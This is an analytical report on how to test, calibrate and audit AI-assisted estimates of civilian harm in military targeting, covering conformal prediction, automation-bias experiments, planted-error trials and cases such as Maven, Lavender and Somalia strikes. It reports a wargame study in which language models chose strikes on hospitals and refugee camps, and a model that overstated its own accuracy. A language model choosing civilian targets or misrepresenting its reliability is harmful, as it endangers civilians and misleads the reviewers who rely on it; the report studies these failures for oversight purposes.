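If the errors are consistent, analysts can correct future forecasts. The simplest method is a lookup table made from past outcomes. In the example, a raw forecast of 1 percent would become 3 percent, 5 would become 10, and 20 would stay at 20. With many different forecast values, a smooth curve is less sensitive to chance. A common choice works on the log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p):

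Corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

With *a* = −0.3 and *b* = 0.68, forecasts of 1, 5 and 20 percent become about 3, 9 and 22 percent. The evaluator chooses *a* and *b* using one set of strikes, then tests the correction on later ones, because almost any correction would look good on the strikes used to choose it.

This correction does not change the ranking of the strikes, so it cannot improve discrimination. If the software gives a crowded shelter and an empty warehouse the same forecast, they will still have the same forecast after the correction, and only better information can separate them.

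Evaluators also have to decide which causes of harm the forecast should cover. The formal method leaves out misidentification and weapon failures, which together caused 92 percent of the incidents in McNeal's figures. Suppose an analyst correctly estimates a 1 percent chance of harm when the target is correctly identified, but 2 percent of targets are misidentified and 90 percent of strikes on those targets harm civilians. The total risk is then (0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × 90), or about 2.8 percent. Increasing the predicted blast radius to make up the difference would exaggerate the danger to neighbours without addressing misidentification. The approver should see the total risk, while the engineers and intelligence staff each need the part they can improve.

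Fitting estimates to incomplete outcome records can make the estimates worse, as the example of the city and the area investigators cannot reach showed. Lewis and Goodman call this kind of feedback a "vicious cycle". Nobody should use a set of outcome records to lower estimates until a random sample of strikes has shown how much harm those records miss.

Changes to approval rules can also cancel the effect of a good correction. If a correction raises a forecast from 5 to 10 casualties and a command responds by doubling its limit, the approver has a more accurate number, but the same level of command still approves the same strikes. That may be a legitimate policy choice, but the command should record it as one.

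### From one war to the next

A correction that works in one campaign may fail in the next, because conditions can differ greatly even between wars that begin less than two years apart. According to JCOA, the enemy in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was mostly a uniformed army located away from civilian areas. In Afghanistan, fighters wore no uniforms and hid among the population, and US forces relied more on judgements about hostile behaviour. An error rate from the invasion of Iraq would have been a poor guide to errors in Afghanistan.

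Some distribution shift is fairly easy to handle. Suppose strikes harm civilians 1 percent of the time in rural areas and 10 percent of the time in cities. In a war with 900 rural strikes and 100 urban ones, the overall rate is 1.9 percent. If the next war has 500 of each, the rate rises to 5.5 percent, which an evaluator can predict by weighting the old rural and urban rates by their shares of the new strikes.

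The adjustment is much harder when the rates themselves change. If displaced families have crowded into the cities and the urban rate is now 20 percent, the overall rate will be 10.5 percent. Reweighting the old data could not reveal this, because the old war had no cities this crowded. The British study raises a similar concern about a larger war. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that some of its staff doubt whether current levels of surveillance and scrutiny could continue at a high tempo with limited stocks of munitions. A low rate of harm achieved with hours of observation would not carry over to strikes observed for only minutes.

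Research on machine learning gives little reason to expect software's uncertainty estimates to stay calibrated on their own when the data changes. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on data that increasingly differed from the training data. All of them became less reliable as the difference grew, and good calibration on the original kind of data did not guarantee good calibration on the new kind. The problem is general, but the tests used images, text and online advertising data, so they do not provide error rates for military software.

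Evaluators should therefore test a correction by leaving out whole campaigns. For example, they could choose the correction using strikes in Iraq and Syria, then test it on strikes in Yemen. The more usual approach is to pool all the strikes and hold back a random tenth, but this would put neighbouring strikes from the same week in both the data used to choose the correction and the data used to test it. It also wouldn't show how well the correction works in a new war. The results of leaving out campaigns will be rough because there are only a handful of them, but if a correction works in three campaigns and fails badly in the fourth, commanders have some idea of what to expect in a fifth.

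### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction is a popular way to put a range around the output of any model, including one whose workings nobody understands. It uses the model's past errors. To get an upper limit that should hold for 90 percent of strikes, an evaluator could take these steps:

1. Collect past strikes that played no part in building the model.
2. For each one, subtract the estimate from the actual number of casualties.
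3. Sort the results from lowest to highest. With *n* strikes, find the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that number to each new estimate.

With 99 past strikes, the evaluator subtracts estimated from actual casualties for each strike, sorts the differences from lowest to highest, and takes the 90th. If it is 3, a new estimate of 5 casualties gets an upper limit of 8. However bad the model is, the probability that actual casualties stay within a limit set this way is at least 90 percent, provided that the old and new strikes are exchangeable, meaning that their order could be shuffled without changing the probabilities. Strikes from different wars are not exchangeable, and the full set of proposed targets is not exchangeable with the ones that commanders approve.

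The guarantee also applies to the average over all strikes, not to each type. If 90 percent of strikes are rural and the toll stays within the limit in 98 percent of them, it could stay within the limit in only 18 percent of urban strikes and the overall rate would still be 90 percent. Separate limits for cities would help, but each needs its own past cases, and the method needs at least 999 past strikes to give a finite 99.9 percent limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover how far the toll can exceed the limit, so in the 10 percent of cases above a limit of 8, the toll might be 9 or 90.

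Newer versions relax the main assumption but require other information. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), Barber, Candès and colleagues give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one and prove a bound on how much coverage is lost. The bound depends on how different the old and new data are, which a command does not know on the first day of a war. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès widen the range after each miss and narrow it after each success. Over a long run, this gives the right coverage even as conditions change. But this method relies on learning each outcome before making many more forecasts, and a count of civilian deaths may take months, by which time the campaign may be over.

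Conformal limits are still worth calculating in a long campaign with steady conditions and well-investigated outcomes. A command should state which past strikes the limits are based on, and should not present "90 percent" as a guarantee for the particular building under consideration.

### Reporting underestimates and overestimates separately

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when a score averages over many strikes. Suppose analysts forecast a 5 percent chance of civilian harm for each of 500 strikes in cities and 500 in the desert. In the cities, 45 strikes harm civilians, which is nearly twice the forecast rate. In the desert, 5 do, which is a fifth of the forecast rate. The total is still the 50 harmful strikes the analysts expected. Expected calibration error is also zero, because all 1,000 strikes had the same forecast and fall into one group.

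An underestimate can lead an approver to accept deaths that a correct figure would have prevented. An overestimate can stop a lawful strike or delay it while staff seek higher approval, and troops waiting for support may be harmed. Lewis and Goodman argue, as Garlasco did to Defense Daily, that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom of action. This suggests that a calibration study could appeal to officers who expect it only to restrict them. But more freedom to strike in the desert does not compensate families harmed by underestimates in the cities, so a single figure that offsets one error against the other is the wrong basis for deciding whether the method is good enough.

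For casualty counts, an evaluator can report two averages:

Average shortfall = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (actual − estimated), counting only strikes where the actual number was higher

Average excess = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (estimated − actual), counting only strikes where the estimate was higher

Across all 1,000 targets in the approval example, the shortfall and the excess are both 0.5 casualties per target, so the net error is zero. Across the 500 approved strikes, the shortfall is 1 casualty per strike and the excess is zero, an underestimate that the overall average doesn't show.

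Neither figure should be zero for an honest forecast of uncertain events. If one strike in ten kills ten people and nobody can tell which, a forecast of one death per strike is correct on average, but it will be too high by one death nine times and too low by nine deaths once. The evaluator should compare the shortfall with the amount the analysts' own probabilities imply, which in this example is 0.9 deaths per strike. A much larger shortfall would mean that the analysts had understated the danger. If it persisted, that would be a reason to raise the estimates during the campaign, under alarm rules the command had set in advance.

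## Testing the AI system and its users before deployment

Testers can't calculate calibration scores on the first day of a war because there are no outcomes to compare with the estimates. Until there are, they have to use cases whose answers they already know. They need to find out how often the software is wrong in conditions like those of the coming war, and how often reviewers notice its mistakes. A very accurate program whose reviewers have stopped looking for mistakes may be more dangerous than a fairly inaccurate one whose reviewers catch them.

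### Testing the software in unfamiliar conditions

Developers usually test a model on a random share of their images. As with the strikes in the last section, this test is too easy, because neighbouring video frames can end up in both the training and test sets. Even if frames of the same town are hours apart, the model has already learned what the town looks like. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper on autonomous weapons, gives the general reason for stricter tests: developers train these models instead of programming them, so nobody can reliably predict how they will behave outside their training conditions.

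A test team should therefore choose conditions that the developers left out or rarely included.

| Condition | How to test it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| New region | Keep every image of one country out of training | Loss of accuracy compared with familiar regions |
| Bad weather and darkness | Film the same streets in clear air, snow, dust and at night | Missed people and false alarms in each |
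| Occlusion | Put a known number of volunteers under trees, awnings and lorries | Share of the people *present* that the software finds |
| Outdated inputs | Supply images and records of different ages, some with the dates removed | How often the software warns the user or widens its range |
| Displaced people | Use surveyed buildings in towns that families have fled or crowded into | Undercounts, separately for each kind of town |

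The planted school labels and the building surveys described earlier supply the answers for the last two rows. The first three rows need new footage, but volunteers and a drone can provide much of it cheaply in peacetime.

As with the planted schools, an overall score could hide failures in the rarer conditions, so the testers should set a minimum score for each condition before they see any results.

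Conditions can also occur together. Each of the five in the table can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations, and testing 300 cases of each would take 9,600 cases. Few teams could manage that, so they should test each condition separately and then test the combinations they expect in a particular war, such as a snowbound city full of displaced families.

The software should also be able to return "cannot tell" instead of an estimate. Testers can give it images in which nobody could count the people, such as a street under thick cloud, and record how often the software still produces a number.

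The developers should never see the test cases, or they may tune the software to them. This requires testers who do not work for the developers, and such testers may be hard to find. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of the Iran campaign cites experts who warn that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, test facilities and evaluation processes to verify fast-changing AI systems independently.

### Old accuracy figures for Maven

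Katrina Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, gives the best-known accuracy figures for Maven's detectors. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to around 30 percent.

These numbers are out of date, because the developers have had almost three years to replace the models. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer numbers. Even in 2024 they were weak evidence of how well the models could detect civilians, since a tank is larger than a person and is rarely indoors. They were also incomplete, because they gave detection rates without false alarm rates. They are still a useful warning of how much the weather can affect detection.

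An older Air Force experiment gives a clearer example of distribution shift. Major General Daniel Simpson described it at a 2021 conference, Defense One reported. Developers had trained a target-recognition model to find a single missile viewed at an angle. Testers then gave it images of several missiles, taken from nearly overhead by a different sensor. The model was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at about 90 percent. The inflated estimate was arguably a worse failure than the errors, because a reviewer who saw it would have had less reason to check the results.

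Israel's reported test of Lavender, a system for identifying suspected militants, measured only part of the risk to civilians. According to +972 Magazine's April 2024 investigation, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had marked and found it about 90 percent accurate at identifying links to Hamas. The army then authorised its wide use. A random sample is the right way to measure that error rate, and it is more than most militaries have been reported to do. But the test checked only whether the marked person was a militant, not who would be nearby when the bomb fell. And if the system marked as many as 37,000 people, as the magazine's sources said, a 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. Israel disputes this description of the system, as discussed below.

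### Recognising protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect. According to Just Security's 2026 article *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article argues that the data used to train military AI come mostly from combat, so the emblems seem to be missing or treated as background. Aid groups can also look like soldiers to software because they travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and often talk by radio.

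The article proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Before using the software in a region, a commander would also have to confirm that testers had validated it for the aid groups and civilian conditions there.

The case for the test is good, but parts of it are guesswork. The training data are secret, so the claim about missing emblems is an inference. Just Security also raises a "very real possibility" that software nominated the cars hit in Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023 after people loaded water containers into them. It offers no direct evidence, and General McKenzie said the strike team in Kabul began following Ahmadi's car because it had stopped at a suspect compound.

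The Pentagon does not seem to have replied publicly. One likely objection is that an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, but the article argues that such a crime would not cancel the duty to protect everyone else. A harder problem is that cameras may not detect a marking. When Israeli drones struck a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in April 2024, the cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the Israeli military said that the drone's camera could not pick it out at night. The logo is also not one of the three Geneva emblems, so a test limited to them would not have included it. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a marking that sensors could detect across several frequencies. The Just Security article describes the existing proposals as technically difficult to adopt widely and calls for testing with today's emblems to start now.

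A useful test would show the software emblems of different sizes, some of them dirty, torn or seen from the side, through both daylight and infrared cameras. Testers would check whether the software detects each emblem and whether detection changes the recommendation, because a vision model might correctly label a red crescent on a building while a separate ranking program leaves the building on the target list.

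Testers should also digitally remove the emblem from images of a working clinic and run the images through the software again. The estimate of how many people are inside should stay the same. If it falls, the software has learned to treat unmarked buildings as emptier, and a new emblem requirement could make unmarked clinics less safe.

### Language models in a simulated war

Testers need different methods for language models, which may summarise a target file or suggest what to attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets such models choose. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, all general-purpose models that were publicly available at the time.

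In each simulation, six copies of one model played six fictional countries through a 14-turn crisis that began with a surprise attack. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were strikes on dual-use targets, such as a port or a power station. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for a total of 90 across all models.

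| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

Six countries with three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 percent of them. A planning assistant that suggested bombing a hospital that often would still be unacceptable. The number of civilian strikes differed significantly, in the statistical sense, only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and it varied little by region.

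Drinkall also assigned each type of civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of casualties, called a simulated non-combatant casualty value. The average value of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which is a good reason to test models over long sessions and not only with single questions.

The setup probably influenced the results. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the listed actions were strikes of some kind, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study did not compare the models with human players. Newer models, or versions adapted for military use, could behave quite differently.

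The casualty values cannot validate real estimates, and Drinkall does not claim they can. For each type of target, the value is the average death toll of the three deadliest events found in a database of attacks from 2015 to 2024. For railway stations, those events killed 61, 18 and 12 people, giving a value of 30. If there had been 100 attacks on stations and the other 97 had killed nobody, the true average would be 0.91 deaths, and the synthetic value would be about 33 times too high.

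A few events also have a large effect on the values. The hospital value of 210 depends heavily on one event with 471 deaths; the other two had 100 and 60. The appendix dates that event to 2015, but 471 is the toll that Gaza's health ministry gave for the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in October 2023. US intelligence estimated that the explosion killed 100 to 300 people and thought a Palestinian rocket probably caused it. If this is the same event, the hospital value depends largely on a disputed count from an explosion that may not have been an air strike. An attack in Congo that killed ten people contributes to the values for both ports and telecom hubs.

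The main problem is that the models never estimated harm, and better data would not solve it. The models chose from a list of options, and the researcher assigned a number of deaths to each. A hospital strike counted as 210 deaths regardless of the weapon used or whether the building was full or evacuated. The experiment cannot show whether a model would correctly forecast the harm from a particular strike.

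To test how well a language model summarizes an approval file, which is the job it is more likely to be given, testers could insert one important fact about civilians into each of several hundred files, such as a two-year-old note that a warehouse now contains a clinic. They would then count how often the summary keeps the fact and its date, and how often it adds something not in the documents. They should repeat each case with the documents in a different order, since a model may include a fact when it is on the first page but omit it when it is on the fortieth.

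### A damage model for a different problem

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models harm to civilians when a military attacks an enemy's AI system, for example when malware in a command network also disables a hospital that shares its servers. The model is a structured set of concepts and rules and was not trained on records of past strikes. The paper's title could easily mislead someone looking for a validated estimator.

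Maathuis and Cools tested the model on one invented cyberattack. One rule triggers a warning of collateral damage when the quality score of the enemy system's data is 0.5 or lower, and in the example the score is 0.45. Another calls for precautions when severe harm is at least 75 percent likely, and in the example the likelihood is 81 percent. Both rules work as written, and the attackers consider delaying the malware. The test shows that the software can apply the rules and record its reasons, which would help an auditor. But Maathuis and Cools chose the inputs themselves, and because the attack is invented, there is no real outcome to check the 81 percent against.

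### Experiments on automation bias

The experiment closest to a targeting decision is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues. Volunteers briefly saw a series of aerial images labelled as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall the label for one of the images and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a recommendation, and the volunteers could change their decisions. The recommendations were random, but when one contradicted a volunteer's decision, the volunteer reversed it in most cases. Accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

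The volunteers were not trained targeting staff, and a fading memory is easier to overrule than a file of evidence. But professionals can also be swayed by AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with advice that supposedly came from AI, and deliberately made that advice wrong for 12 of 40 scans.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
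|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced participants in the mammography experiment did better, but even the best group misread more than half of the scans that came with wrong advice. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found a smaller effect across several medical studies, with wrong computer advice raising the risk of an incorrect decision by 26 percent compared with no advice. The results are not directly comparable, because the mammography experiment had no group without advice and some of its scans may have been difficult.

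People can also rely too much on software to alert them to problems. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded to 97 percent of a set of events on their instruments, while those whose aid failed to flag the events responded to 59 percent. Similarly, a reviewer using the civilian alerts discussed earlier may treat the absence of an alert as a completed check.

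In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew the most. A one-hour introduction to a targeting system might therefore increase overreliance, so testers should measure how the course affects users' reliance on the system before a command depends on that training.

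### A trial with planted errors

None of these experiments used real approvers with real target files, but a military could run one that does. It would give the approvers who will use the system past cases with known outcomes, in a copy of the system with no connection to live operations. In some files, the testers would replace the system's estimate with one that is far too low. The main result would be how often the approvers catch the error.

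The planted errors should resemble errors the software really makes. For example, the headcount could leave out an extension visible in the photograph, or the words "no civilians seen" could be based on ten minutes of video. Reviewers must be able to discover each error, or the trial would measure luck. Testers can add a separate group of files with too little evidence for any answer, where the right response is to ask for more surveillance.

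The trial should randomly assign reviewers to three groups. The first group gets no software estimate, the second sees the estimate at the start, and reviewers in the third write down their own estimates before seeing the software's. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 files describe strikes that would harm civilians, and the software gets half of those 200 wrong.

| Way of working | Harmful strikes caught, software right (of 100) | Harmful strikes caught, software far too low (of 100) | Harmless strikes wrongly stopped (of 800) |
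|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Software estimate first | 95 | 30 | 40 |
| Reviewer's own estimate first | 92 | 60 | 50 |

The second group missed 70 of the 100 errors, which shows severe automation bias. In normal use, reviewers may still do better with the software than without it, because errors would probably be much rarer than in the test. If the software's estimate is too low for only 5 percent of harmful strikes, reviewers who see it first would catch about 92 percent of all harmful strikes, compared with 70 percent without the software. If it is too low for 40 percent, perhaps because the war is in a new region, they would catch 69 percent. Reviewers who write their own estimate before seeing the software's would catch 79 percent in that case, and only two percentage points fewer than those who see the software's first in the 5 percent case.

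A command therefore needs the results of both tests before it can choose. It will rarely know the software's error rate in the next war, so there is a good case for making reviewers commit to their own estimates first, if they have time.

A trial with many errors also keeps reviewers unusually alert. Some sessions should last a full shift and contain only one or two errors, as real work does more often, and the catch rate will probably be lower. The trial needs many reviewers to estimate that rate precisely. If 20 people see five planted errors each and catch 30 of the 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 19 to 41 percent, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer.

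### How many minutes each target gets

Reviewers who do well in a trial could do worse under time pressure, so the trial should give them only as much time as they will have in a war. For example, if 20 reviewers work one 12-hour shift and face 1,000 targets, they have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes per target, with no allowance for meals or handovers. If two people must check every target independently, they have 7.2 minutes for each check.

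Warnings quickly use up reviewers' time. The hypothetical school checker in the earlier section flagged about 108 of 1,000 targets. If every file takes ten minutes and each flagged one takes another hour, the reviewers need 16,480 minutes, or 2,080 more than they have. The command would have to add three reviewers or strike fewer targets.

The number of targets is realistic for the first day in Iran, but this is not a reconstruction of that day, because the number of reviewers is not public and staff had prepared many of the targets before the war. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, the same 20 people would have had 42 minutes for each.

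The review times reported from Gaza are much shorter. One of +972 Magazine's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no known female operatives, so any woman must have been marked by mistake. At that speed, one person could review 1,000 names in under six hours. The check would also miss most errors. If 100 of the 1,000 people were wrongly marked and five of those were women, it would catch the five women and miss the 95 men.

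In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF also said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules. The statement describes what analysts were required to do but gives no review times. Both accounts could be accurate if analysts did not follow the rules. Logs of when each file was opened and approved could settle much of the dispute. A July 2026 article in Just Security cites the reports on Lavender as a sign that human control may be a weak safeguard when operators defer to the software.

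Testers can find a minimum safe review time by repeating the planted-error trial with different time limits per target, such as one, five, 15 and 60 minutes. If reviewers catch far fewer errors when they have less than 15 minutes, the command can estimate how many targets they can safely review in a day.

### More information, or a number to lean on

Supporters of AI in targeting expect it to give reviewers more information and time. General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using it to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. An analyst who no longer has to copy detections between eight or nine systems could spend that time looking for civilian sites such as clinics. But the command might use the time to strike more targets instead. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations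 Command, told ABC17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders have to make decisions.

Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that casualty cutoffs had already encouraged commanders to treat proportionality as arithmetic, and that AI will strengthen the habit by producing more figures, faster, with an appearance of precision. A commander may anchor on the first figure and adjust too little when new information arrives. Commanders who accept such figures for years may lose the ability to judge without them.

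Dorsey is right that even a perfect forecast would leave the legal question open. But without a numerical estimate, a commander would still have some expectation of how many people will die, and nobody could check it unless it was written down. Dorsey also goes too far in suggesting that algorithms cannot handle uncertainty. The probability forecasts described earlier handle it explicitly, although the standard worksheet does not.

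The psychological claims are plausible, but Dorsey supports them with other research and reports from Gaza, not with measurements of commanders. A trial could test for anchoring by giving two groups the same file, with a software estimate of 2 casualties for one group and 20 for the other. If the groups' own final estimates averaged 4 and 14, more than half of the artificial gap would have carried over into their judgement. To test for lost skill, a command could have its reviewers work without the software for a day every six months and compare their scores.

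Witnesses raised similar worries at a congressional hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses included Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The experiments on automation bias support that warning. But nobody on the witness list represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was a poor source of evidence on how well the Pentagon's reviewers perform.

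David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process leading to a strike and AI that controls it. In practice this is a matter of degree, even when a person approves every target. The planted-error trial can measure it by changing the software's answer, keeping the evidence in the files the same, and counting how many approvals change. If nine in ten decisions follow the altered answer, the software is largely in control. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting, and that proportion would be worth asking for.

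## Auditing estimates during operations

During a war, auditors depend on records saved at the time. If an analyst changes the software's headcount from 12 to 4 and the system keeps only the 4, nobody can later tell whether the analyst or the software was wrong.

### What to save with each estimate

An auditor should be able to rerun an old estimate and see what the approver saw.

| Entry in the log | What to save | What an auditor can't do without it |
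|---|---|---|
| Software | Version and settings of every model involved, or "none" | Find other strikes that relied on a faulty version |
| Inputs | Images, database entries and reports, each with the date of the original observation | Tell a bad model from old information |
| Output | The original figure or label, with its range or probability | Measure calibration |
| Human changes | Each edit, with its author, time and reason | Learn whether people improve the estimates or make them worse |
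| Decision | What the approver saw, for how long, and whether they approved the strike | Detect rubber-stamping; study rejected targets |
| Outcome | The outcome record, its date and any later revision | Score the estimate |

The first row includes the word "none" because a blank could also mean that nobody filled it in. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the log has to keep the text it produced as well as the version number. Software can write most of these entries automatically, adding new lines instead of overwriting old ones. For a spoken field estimate, a radio recording and a short note afterwards may be the best record available.

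### The strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing beside it. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

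In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the command also said nobody had found errors in the vetting or the collateral damage estimate.

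The first statement is weak evidence if nobody recorded when staff used AI. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. Dorsey told The Independent that the second statement implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. That may be right, but the spokesperson represented the coalition force in Iraq and Syria, and the records could be with the 18th Airborne Corps in North Carolina, which used Maven for the strikes. Even if they are, an auditor can't use them until someone produces them.

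Al-Rawi had stepped out of his home after hearing noise overhead and died within seconds, so the analyst may have been right that nobody was near the car. The car may or may not have been a proper target. Without the log, an auditor cannot tell which part of the process failed or check the other targets for the same fault.

Without a record of which strikes used AI, no one can compare them with strikes that did not. Even a record with some errors would make the comparison less accurate. Suppose that 4 percent of 500 strikes with AI harm civilians, against 2 percent of 500 without it. If staff record the use of AI wrongly for 30 percent of each group, the rates will appear to be 3.4 and 2.6 percent, reducing the difference from 2 percentage points to 0.8.

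According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's computer vision, has a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label could help an auditor, but only if staff copied it into the strike file.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Without such records, outsiders can only compare one period with another. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) does this for Somalia, where Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. It uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes, compiled from an older database and thousands of additional sources, most of them local. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

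| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The data support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. They do not support the claim that Maven caused the extra deaths, which a reader might infer from the headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Shabibi names other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures.

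Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but if the fractions represent 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Maven could have contributed to the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets.

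The rules of engagement had also changed around March 2017, when the Trump administration made part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened a requirement for near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The "before" period therefore includes about nine months under the looser rules. The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians* (2019) describes three farm workers killed while sleeping under a tree on 12 November 2017, weeks before Maven arrived.

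The strike near El Burr in April 2018, which killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter, falls in the "after" period. The misidentification can be explained without AI. A military investigator called time "the biggest factor", according to The Intercept (2023). Some of the team had no experience with drone video, and they disagreed about how many people were in the truck.

December 2017 is also a doubtful starting date, because special operators in Somalia reportedly found Maven useless at first and disconnected it. Kraus (2026) reports this in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, and adds that the operators later found some use for the software, though more than half of its detections were wrong. An unknown share of the 153 strikes therefore had no help from Maven.

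The strike counts are uncertain too. A UN analysis reported by the news site Horn Diplomat counted 74 airstrikes in Somalia from January 2016 to October 2017 and classed only 14 as US-supported. Airwars' count of 64 covers a slightly different period and may include attacks by other forces, though the UN may also have missed some American strikes. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) warns that Airwars' broad criteria suit a search for hidden harm but make its totals less useful for comparing periods. That criticism rests on data from 2023, when Turkish drones were active, so it may apply less to 2017.

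Kraus writes that Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018. If the Pentagon had chosen their order at random, researchers could have separated Maven's effect from the effects of other changes by comparing sites that had the software with sites still waiting for it under the same rules. Suppose the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 14 to 20 percent at sites with Maven and from 14 to 19 percent at sites without it. The best estimate of Maven's effect would be one percentage point rather than the full six-point rise at the sites that had it.

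Such a study would need about 600 strikes in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even a difference as large as 14 versus 20 percent. The researchers would have to count total deaths at each site as well as deaths per strike, because a tool that halved deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes would raise total deaths by half.

### The van at Barisha

Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, also describes a strike during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, on 26 October 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat, who lost an arm, says the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

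The US military's 14-page review concluded that the Baghdadi raid had harmed no civilians, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. Officials said the men were combatants who had ignored warning shots, and Central Command called the allegations "not credible".

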